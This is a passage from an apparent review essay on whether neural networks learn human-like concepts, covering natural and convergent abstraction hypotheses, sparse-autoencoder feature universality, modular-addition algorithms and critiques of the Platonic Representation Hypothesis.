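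In a comment on Harwood's essay, Wentworth agrees that learners need to share an environment, but not that they need the same senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. In his view, weak or specialised learners use only some of the natural abstractions, while highly capable general ones can use nearly all of them. He accepts that the hypothesis would be false if learners with different goals failed to converge even though their goals required general abilities and they had those abilities.

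This makes the hypothesis hard to test on game-playing programs. If KataGo lacks the human concept of a safe group, one can say that KataGo is too specialised. If AlphaZero has the human concept of king safety, that fits both the hypothesis and Harwood's view, because AlphaZero and human players have the same board and the same goal. The hypothesis does predict that the concepts of specialised systems come from a limited, shared set. Finding that each network used its own arbitrary mixtures would count against this prediction.

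According to another comment on the essay, two programs playing on the same grid would need to predict each other, which would give them a reason to learn each other's distinctions. This could explain why language models learn human concepts even where nothing in the physical world favours them, since people and their ideas are a large part of what these models have to predict. It doesn't explain AlphaZero's concepts, because AlphaZero trained only against itself.

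Most networks also learn from photographs and texts that people thought worth making. Their shared concepts may therefore reflect human interests and the scale at which people live. A network trained only on simulations of quantum particles might learn very different concepts. Even AlphaZero's concepts may partly reflect human tastes, since people invented chess and shaped its rules over centuries.

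People don't always converge on the same concepts. One reader of Wentworth's 2021 post objected that languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, although human brains are all very similar. This is good evidence against the idea that learners automatically use the same concepts, but weaker evidence against a claim that Chan and colleagues list separately, that general learners *can* learn the same concepts. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but acquires one after very few examples. If machine concepts were like that, people could understand them even if they hadn't thought of them first.

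### Convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (Kulveit, 2026) proposes a less ambitious explanation, by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes despite their very different ancestors, because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. But the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. Kulveit similarly expects learners to converge on the same concepts when they have similar data, pressures and goals. They may diverge when any of these differs.

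The most general pressure toward shared concepts is the need to save memory and computation. A full physical description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but for many purposes a learner can treat the apple as one object with a position and a momentum. The saving is so large that Kulveit expects animals, vision networks and even video compression programs to arrive at something like the concept of an object. Concepts such as money or promises would depend on much more, including exposure to people or their writing.

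Such agreement can be fragile. An image classifier usually labels ordinary photographs as a person would, but a change that people barely notice can make it confidently label a picture of an apple as a toaster. Its concept of a toaster therefore matches the human one on natural photographs but not beyond them.

Kulveit then describes an experiment by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that fooled them made sense to people. Changing a cloud into a mountain gave it a dark outline and turned its white into snow, and changing an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and gave it spikes. Kulveit concludes that networks can learn human-like concepts of mountains and elephants from pictures on the internet, but only with some constraint that makes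 them consistent across scales.

KataGo's weakness against ring attacks fits the same pattern. But ring attacks also beat a transformer, so changing a network's design doesn't always bring it closer to the human concept.

In a comment, one reader questioned whether the hypothesis differs from Wentworth's. If learners converge whenever they have limited resources and need to predict accurately, the required pressures are practically universal, and the concepts might as well be called natural. The two hypotheses differ only if convergence takes more than that. Ordinary classifiers suggest that it does, because they have limited resources and a strong incentive to be accurate but still get the altered pictures wrong. Wentworth could answer that they make these errors because they are not yet capable enough.

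Kulveit's hypothesis would be less plausible if learners with similar data, designs and goals regularly ended up with different concepts. But a defender could dismiss almost any such result by saying the learners weren't similar enough, so a real test would have to specify beforehand which differences should matter, such as training on one resolution or on several. If very different learners had the same concepts even under adversarial attack, Kulveit's hypothesis could still be true, but Wentworth's would be the better explanation.

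### Variety in the training data

Kulveit leaves open which differences in the data matter. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) suggests that variety is crucial. Hilton and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and traps on the way to a coin. They identified features in the network that people could understand, used what they had learned to edit the network, and checked which hazards the edited versions could no longer handle. This worked, but they noticed that their results depended on CoinRun's levels being generated by a program. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that networks learn more interpretable features when their training environments are more varied.

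Different learners probably arrive at the same concepts because varied training makes shortcuts useless. In a game with only a few fixed levels, a network can learn to jump whenever a certain piece of scenery appears. With thousands of levels, the scenery no longer predicts when to jump, so the network has to recognise enemies and gaps. The evidence comes from Hilton and colleagues, who measured how the interpretability of a network's features relates to its success on levels it hasn't seen. But a relationship between the two doesn't show that general features must be human ones, because variety rules out only the features that work in a few places, and several different sets of features may remain.

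*Facts in Stats* (2025) reports a related test on language models, which had to learn facts that appeared in different textual templates. In one experiment, the researchers took a model trained on low-diversity data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on diverse data. Performance barely improved, so the fault lay in the features that the earlier layers had learned. Features from diverse training allowed perfect performance even when the last layer was trained only on low-diversity data. But these features were fragile, and performance dropped when the researchers unfroze the whole model and continued training it on low-diversity data.

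This supports the first half of the diversity hypothesis, that varied data produce features that work in new cases. It is little evidence for or against the second half, that people can understand those features, because the experiment measured only how useful the features were. A network that learned from highly varied data and did well in new situations, but whose features were hard to understand, would count against the hypothesis. So would a network trained on monotonous data whose features were easy to understand.

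Results from Go suggest that the amount of data is a poor measure of its variety. Even after an enormous number of practice games, KataGo was vulnerable to ring attacks, and adding ring positions to its training didn't protect it from new variations. Either the added positions were not varied enough, or variety alone doesn't produce the concept that human players have. We can't use the hypothesis to determine which is true without a way to measure in advance how much variety is enough.

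### Do concepts become clearer and then alien?

Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI in 2019, has a theory about how concepts change as networks become more capable. Hubinger (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, drawing on their conversations, and cautions that the account is Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The theory is a curve that plots how easy a network is to understand against how capable it is.

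The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, for example, each weight shows how much one input counts. The curve falls for somewhat stronger models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. It rises again as better networks learn clearer concepts. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier that is easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. Both learned from the same collection of photographs, so more varied data can't explain the difference. Olah expected the curve to fall again around human level, as networks learn concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien.

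The late drop in AlphaZero's probe scores for threats and material looks like this last part of the curve. But the drop could have other explanations, and researchers probed the network alone, which is much weaker without the search that makes AlphaZero superhuman.

KataGo is a problem for the curve because it plays far better than any person, but its concept of a safe group seems to be narrower than an amateur's and closer to the confused approximations that Olah expected from weaker networks. A program's strength in a game is evidently not a reliable guide to the quality of each of its concepts. The curve might still hold for individual concepts, but to test that we would need to measure how well a network has mastered each one.

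Hubinger himself doubts that networks must become harder to understand once they surpass human level. He suggests that the difficulty may come from the limits of unaided human readers, and that people with help from AI systems might continue to understand stronger networks. On this view, whether a concept is alien depends on who is trying to understand it.

### Predictions for a new domain

Suppose that a network learns to run an electricity grid better than any engineer. Engineers watch the frequency of the current, which falls when demand exceeds supply. Because the frequency is nearly the same at every socket in a connected region, it meets the redundancy condition almost perfectly. All four theories are compatible with the network's learning this concept, but they differ about the rest of what it learns:

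| Theory | Prediction for the network | Evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Its concepts come from a limited stock, and people can learn the unfamiliar ones unless they are too complex | Capable, general systems that deal with the same grid use different and arbitrary mixtures of quantities |
| Convergent abstractions | It shares engineers' concepts where its data, limits and goals resemble theirs, but the match may fail in extreme conditions | Networks with similar training regularly learn different concepts |
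| Diversity | Its concepts are clear if it trained on many grids and many kinds of failure, and obscure if it trained on one quiet grid | Varied training produces networks that work well on new grids but remain obscure |
| Olah's curve | Its concepts are crisp, but become less familiar as it surpasses the engineers | Networks far above human level still work mainly with the engineers' concepts |

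The diversity hypothesis would be the easiest to test, because researchers could train one copy of a network on a single grid and another on fifty, then compare their features. Deciding between Wentworth and Olah would require finding a concept that the network uses and the engineers lack, then trying to teach it to them, as Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters. Success would favour Wentworth, at least for that concept, but failure would be harder to interpret because his hypothesis allows for concepts too complex for a human brain.

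## Do separately trained networks find the same features?

If learners converge because they learn from similar data under similar pressures, networks trained on the same kind of data should converge the most. Researchers have therefore compared separately trained networks to see whether their individual features match.

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues compared the neurons (single activations) of image classifiers trained from different random weights. Some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks, and some had none. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the principle that different networks learn similar features and connect them into similar circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta Neurons", units that respond to similar visual concepts in vision models with different designs,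 tasks and training data (described in Koepke, Zverev et al., *Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026).

Universality covers both features and circuits, but most of the evidence concerns features alone. Two networks could both detect wheels and windows but combine those features differently to decide whether a picture shows a car.

### How researchers match features

To compare two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both and record how strongly each feature responds. They then calculate the correlation between every feature in one network and every feature in the other:

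r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here *x* and *y* are the responses of the two features to the same input, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. Researchers either take the best match for each feature or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Picking the best of many candidates makes a match look better than it is. Suppose a feature in one network is on for some of ten inputs and off for the rest, and a coin toss decides whether each feature in the other network is on or off for each input. Each feature in the second network then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with the first feature on all ten inputs. If the second network has 10,000 features, about ten will agree perfectly by luck.

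Using more inputs weakens chance matches. With 1,000 inputs, the best of 10,000 coin-toss features would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.12. But most real features are rarely active, so a single shared input can produce a high correlation. If two features are each active on two of 1,000 inputs and share one of those inputs, their correlation is about 0.5. A suitable null baseline therefore preserves how often each feature is active. For example, researchers can shuffle one network's responses among the inputs and search for the best matches again.

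Even if two networks' features match well above chance, the match may reveal little about what the networks have learned. Any two language models receive the word "the" as input, so both will probably have a feature for it, and perhaps even untrained networks would have one.

### One dictionary for several language models

Matching separate dictionaries after training usually pairs only a minority of their features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a single sparse autoencoder on four language models from different families, each with about a billion weights. Each model has its own layers that translate its activations into the shared dictionary and back. For each stretch of text, all four models must use the same 128 features. Half of the time these features are selected using all four models jointly, and otherwise using one model picked at random. Training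 rewards features that reconstruct the activations of all four models.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did. When features were selected for each model independently, the median feature had a correlation of 0.785 between models. The correlations were 1.8 times as high as those for separate dictionaries matched afterwards. On average, the four models had 59 of their 128 selected features in common.

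The training rewarded much of this agreement, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. As a further test, they built a dictionary from three models, froze it, and attached the fourth by training only its translation layers. The new model's correlations were just as high, and the frozen dictionary reconstructed its activations almost as well as a dictionary of its own. However, the new layers had also learned to select the same features as the other models. Fairly simple translations therefore exist between the models' activations, which would be surprising if the models represented text in unrelated ways, but the experiment doesn't show that each model's activations would divide into these features without the others.

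*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for an autoencoder that took input from four models without labels identifying the source. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of their 32 most active features were the same, even if one of the models was new to the autoencoder. One feature, for example, responds to various nationality terms. But here too, trained adapters had first translated the models' activations into a common form.

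Features that models share aren't necessarily features that people understand. Ognev and colleagues had a program describe each feature, then tested how well the description identified the texts that activate the feature. Of the feature-model pairs, 10.6% passed, compared with 4.1–10.2% for the separate dictionaries. These low figures may be partly due to the labelling program. A description that worked for one model usually worked fairly well for the others.

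### Different features from the same network

Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even when they are trained on the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, and they differed only in the seed, the number that determined their random starting weights.

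Because both dictionaries describe the same activations, researchers can compare their features' directions without running any inputs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.7. Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because the best of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional layers would reach a similarity of only about 0.15.

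By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Even across nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available counterpart responded to fragments of words.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features. The larger ones contained some features that the smaller ones lacked, and others that combined several simpler features. They illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but each input then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination such as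 "blue square", each input activates only one, and training favours fewer active features. In a real dictionary, they could break down a feature for Einstein into components that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such components explained only 55% of the variation in the large dictionary's directions, so the breakdown was often incomplete.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and varied the dictionary's size and training texts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data and compared the results with an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens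 (words or parts of words).

| Difference between the autoencoders | Network | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, with 131,000 features | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Seed, with 32,768 features | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Seed, with 16,384 features | GPT-2 | 75% on average |
| Size, 4,096 features against five larger dictionaries | Two embedding models | 69–73%, in all five |
| Training texts | Two embedding models | 26–59% |
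| Data, 5 million tokens against 500 million | Gemma 2 2B | 2% |
| Data, 50 million tokens against 500 million | Gemma 2 2B | 29% |

The studies used different networks and autoencoders, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, Paulo and Belrose also found within a single network that agreement between dictionaries falls as they get larger and rises with longer training. Some of the instability therefore comes from insufficient training. Reconstruction quality is a poor indicator of this instability, because it was nearly at its final level after 5 million tokens, when only 2% of the features matched.

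Unstable features also matter less to the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction, GPT-2's predictions worsened far more than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features, whose descriptions more often referred to phrases and broader meanings. The features that recur are therefore also easier to describe, which is encouraging for the idea that networks converge on human-understandable concepts. However, stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones, and common patterns may simply be easier for an autoencoder to find and for people to name.

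The unstable features of different autoencoders were different directions within much the same region of the activations, just as two surveyors can map the same field with different axes. So they are not just noise, but the region they share is not very specific, since it took up about 60% of the available dimensions.

### When is there a single right answer?

The network stayed the same in all of these comparisons, so the disagreement must come from the tool. This could be because the activations allow several equally good lists of features, or because there is one best list that training fails to find.

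Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, work out when the best list is unique. For sparse autoencoders, they suppose that

z = G · c

where *z* is the list of activations, *c* gives the strength of each concept, and each column of *G* is one concept's direction. At most *s* concepts are present at once. Suppose there are only two activations, and "blue" has the direction (1, 0), "square" has (0, 1) and "blue square" has (1, 1). If the activations are (1, 1), then either the first two concepts are both present or the third is present alone. More data can't settle which is right.

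The ambiguity disappears under two conditions. The first is that in any group of 2*s* directions, none is a combination of the others. The number is 2*s* because two rival explanations with up to *s* concepts each can involve at most 2*s* concepts. In the example, two concepts can be present at once, so any four directions would have to be independent, which is impossible with two activations. The second condition is that the concepts occur in all combinations and at varied strengths. When both conditions hold, any two dictionaries that fit the activations perfectly contain the same concepts, apart from their order and scale.

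Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on the directions, so they lack this guarantee, although researchers can check afterwards whether the condition holds. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Even when a unique answer exists, training may get stuck in a solution that no small adjustment can improve, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain their results.

Peng and colleagues think language models do have a unique list of basic features. They prove, under similar assumptions, that any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree", but they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will retain the most common features of smaller ones, and that compound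 features will eventually separate into their parts. Leask and colleagues expect the opposite. Roughly 70% of features persisted, which supports the prediction, but 30% did not, and the experiments covered only two models.

These results are a reason not to treat any one dictionary as the network's own list of concepts, but they don't show that the network has no such list. They also make a poor match between two networks hard to interpret. If two dictionaries for the same network share only 42% of their features, dictionaries for two networks with identical concepts might share no more. Researchers who find a poor match between networks should first check how well the method matches two dictionaries for the same network.

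### The same sums by different algorithms

Small arithmetic networks are a clearer case because researchers can work out most of the calculation without a sparse autoencoder. Some are trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and must give the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*, the number of hours on the clock.

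One solution that networks learn is known as the clock algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises it as follows:

1. The network places *a* and *b* on several circles, using the cosine and sine of angles such as 2π*ka*/*p*. A larger *k* means more turns around the circle.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), where the sum runs over the circles. The correct answer scores highest.

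A single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With *p* = 31 and *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.98. If the network also uses *k* = 5 and *k* = 12, the scores add up to 3 and 0.75. People don't normally add this way, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks use a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the positions of *a* and *b* on a circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre depends on *a* + *b*, but its distance from the centre depends on *a* − *b*. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and provides very little information, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

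One can tell the algorithms apart by holding *a* − *b* fixed and measuring what fraction of the variation in the correct answer's score remains. Zhong and colleagues reported a fraction of 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. A comparison of features could easily miss this difference. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the waves that make up the clock algorithm also explain 81% of the variation in an artificial example of the pizza algorithm.

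*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that which algorithm a network learns can depend on its training settings, and that one network can contain both algorithms. Other training choices seem to matter less. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the measure was at least 0.976 for every seed and learning rule tested, so none of those networks used the pizza algorithm.

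This looks like a counterexample even to weak universality, which requires only that networks learn the same algorithms. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows mathematically that the disc of midpoints in a pizza network is a flattened version of the doughnut-shaped surface found in other networks, and argues that the networks tend to arrive at the same arrangement of outputs. Whether the algorithms count as the same therefore depends on how much detail one includes. The detail can matter in practice, because only the pizza algorithm has trouble with particular differences between *a* and *b*.

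Large language models may use a different method from the small networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues on how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model reuses its mechanism for ordinary decimal addition for months, weekdays and hours, rather than doing a separate circular calculation for each. Unlike the small networks, it learned from text full of ordinary numbers, which may be why its method is closer to what people learn at school.

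### Shared features without shared computation

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to reproduce the same pictures. The pictures looked almost identical, but the bred networks were much better organised inside. In one that draws a skull, for example, changing a single weight opens and closes the mouth. In the conventionally trained version, changing a weight tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it splits up related information, and entangled, because it mixes in unrelated information.

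The experiment shows that one can't infer similar internals from identical outputs, but it doesn't show that large models are equally disorganised. These networks had to produce only one picture, so nothing in their training rewarded them for treating the mouth as a separate part. If the diversity hypothesis is right, more varied training might have produced better-organised networks.

Similar features don't guarantee similar computation either. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each shared feature fits the inputs that activate it and how it affects a model's output. These scores correlated at only about 0.5 between models. Amplifying a shared feature could push all four models towards the same concept, but amplifying features that merely detect particular tokens did not. Researchers can therefore often reuse a feature's description from one model for another, but they still have to test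 what the feature does in the second model.

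## Do networks trained on images and on text represent things alike?

Researchers can compare whole representations, rather than single features, by checking which inputs each network represents similarly. This works even if the networks take different kinds of input. For example, if an image network represents photographs of a canoe and a kayak similarly, researchers can check whether a language model also represents their captions similarly.

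*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks increasingly agree in this way because they are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and Huh and colleagues expect networks with enough data and capacity to recover that world. Like the natural abstraction hypothesis, this hypothesis attributes agreement to the world, but it concerns similarities between inputs rather than separate concepts that a person could name.

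### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. For certain networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together, the similarity of two observations approaches

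similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

where *P(a, b)* is the probability that both occur together. In such a world, boats appear near water equally often in pictures and in descriptions, so image and text networks would learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could fully convey a total solar eclipse. Because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts, they also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, which excludes AlphaZero.

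For their main test, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the *k* other pictures that an image network represents most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, and measured how far the two lists overlap:

score = average of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here *A(i)* and *B(i)* are the two lists of neighbours for item *i*. Identical lists give a score of 1. If the networks are unrelated and *k* = 10, each item on one list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being on the other. The expected score is then about 0.0098, or roughly one shared neighbour for every ten pictures.

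Language models that predicted text better scored higher against the image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16. That is 16 times chance, but it means the two lists shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, so some of the mismatch probably comes from information the captions leave out.

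### Why larger networks look more alike by chance

Neighbour overlap doesn't measure how far apart the items are. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), takes each network's full table of similarities between inputs and calculates something like the correlation between the two tables. Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even this trend may be an artefact of size. Larger networks tend to be wider, with more activations in each layer. If a network has many more random activations than there are inputs, every input is similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to all the others. Two such networks produce nearly the same table, although they have nothing in common. For purely random activations, CKA is roughly *d* / (*d* + *n*), where *d* is the width and *n*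 the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two random networks of width 1,024 would score about 0.5, and two of width 8,192 about 0.89. Real activations are less random, so the effect on them is harder to predict.

Deeper networks also offer more opportunities for a lucky match. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

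Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a null baseline:

1. They shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer.
2. They search all pairs of layers again and record the best score.
3. They repeat this many times and find the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. They rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

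calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as 0. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and calculated how strongly each measure rises with the language model's ability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
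| CKA | All similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one representation to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which items are near each other | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remains after calibration because the overlap expected by chance depends only on *k* and the number of items, not on width. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

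In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object that the calibration can itself remove a trend in CKA. The best score among shuffled pairs also rises with network size, so the threshold is higher for larger models. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's activations alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its original direction after calibration. Neither the rise in raw CKA nor its disappearance after calibration is therefore good evidence about whether networks converge on a global structure.

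### How near are the neighbours?

Koepke and colleagues question the neighbour overlap as well, because 1,024 pictures are very few. The nearest neighbour of a car in such a small collection may be any vehicle, simply because the collection contains nothing closer. They therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections, using the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Items to choose from | Overlap of 10 nearest | Overlap of single nearest |
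|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is far above the score expected by chance, which is below one in a million for a collection of this size. But it means that the networks share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Two image networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Networks can therefore agree on such close neighbours, and the low score reflects a real difference between the image network and the language model.

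Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. Given millions of pictures, an image network can find another car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption that names the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they come from different pictures.

This changes how to interpret the agreement that remained after calibration. Ten items out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%, which in a collection of a million would be 10,000 items. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% at every collection size, the score stayed stable. So the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local covers neighbourhoods large enough to hold a whole category of things. Koepke and colleagues think the local agreement that remains and the global agreement that disappears both reflect the same coarse overlap.

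The criticism that "local" is a misleading word for the nearest 1% of items is correct. Shi and colleagues reach a compatible mathematical result. With a fixed number of neighbours, a larger collection tests agreement at shorter distances, so the falling score is at least partly an effect of scale. Neither point undermines the finding that networks agree more about which items are neighbours than about how far apart items are.

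Koepke and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, using generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement between image and language models only up to about 100–250 words. Measured with CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between pictures, this agreement was 83–92% of that between two image networks. When the researchers instead compared how the models rank all pairs of pictures by distance, the figure was only 51–58%.

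One result fits their account less well. When pairs were ranked within a single category, agreement between image and text networks was 77–85% of the level for two image networks, a higher percentage than when all pairs were ranked. If the models shared only broad categories, we would expect a lower percentage within a category. They seem to share some finer distinctions too, although far fewer than two image networks do.

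The trend with better language models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models improved without becoming more similar to DINOv2, and the original trend line predicted their similarity scores worse than a simple average would. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well a model predicts text or completes everyday descriptions. They kept the image networks fixed, so better image networks might still raise the similarity scores.

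### Relations without distances

Unlike CKA, a measure of neighbours covers only nearby items and ignores distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of these two differences matters. They needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

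They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared neighbour or link the weight

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

*D₁* and *D₂* are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling. A smaller *τ* reduces the weight more for the same difference in length. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at *τ* = 1 and 0.00007 at *τ* = 0.01.

After calibration, overlap in both neighbours and tree links generally rose with the models' ability. The rise weakened as You and colleagues required closer agreement on distances. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related across the whole collection, not only among nearby items. Some weakening is unavoidable because the strictest settings reject almost any difference. The general pattern agrees with that of Gröger and colleagues.

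The claim about the whole collection is less secure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that image and language models share. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test. The remaining shared links are more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that they increase with model size.

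### Untrained networks can be more alike than trained ones

Shuffling removes agreement that would arise between unrelated inputs, but it can't show how much of the rest comes from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, checked this for 14 language models by giving them 800 reasoning problems, then repeating the comparison with random weights:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
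|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of 5 nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike on both measures. The overlap of neighbours can't be due to chance, since unrelated networks would score about 0.006. It probably arose because all the models received the same texts and had similar designs. If two problems share most of their words, even a random network may give them similar activations.

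This is a good reason to compare trained networks with untrained ones, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero's concepts. But the experiment covers only language models. An image network and a language model receive different inputs, so a shared text can't make them agree in the same way. The experiment also doesn't show that training leads language models to different concepts. Untrained models may agree on superficial resemblances between texts, and training may replace these with fewer but more meaningful ones.

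Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe that predicts whether one model will answer correctly was right 66% of the time when applied to other models, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding information changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers. The shared signal was weak, and the models seem to make little use of it, at least in the linear form that the researchers removed.

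### Networks that predict what happens next

The hypothesis might hold better for networks that have to predict how the world changes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict the next state of a simulated scene after an action, such as pushing an object or moving through a maze. Each combined a new predictor with an existing image network, which stayed fixed. The predictors shared a design, but the image networks had learned in different ways.

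Li and colleagues measured how much each predictor's neighbours overlapped with those of a reference predictor built on a small version of DINOv2. In most of the five environments, the overlap grew during training for predictors built on two other transformers, SigLIP and MAE. Early in training, the overlap was usually lower than that between the image networks themselves, and it often recovered later, so it didn't simply come from the image networks. The researchers also joined layers from two predictors with a small adapter, and for several pairs the combined network could still plan well.

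A predictor built on ResNet, an older convolutional network, stayed far from the reference. Li and colleagues attribute this to its different architecture. But the predictor was also much worse at most tasks, succeeding 26% of the time in one pushing task, compared with 68–90% for the others. Huh and colleagues would expect a weak model to differ. The experiment can't show whether architecture or weak performance explains the difference. It also compares only networks that learn from images of the same scenes, so it doesn't test whether images and text lead to the same representation.

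### The best reply from the defenders

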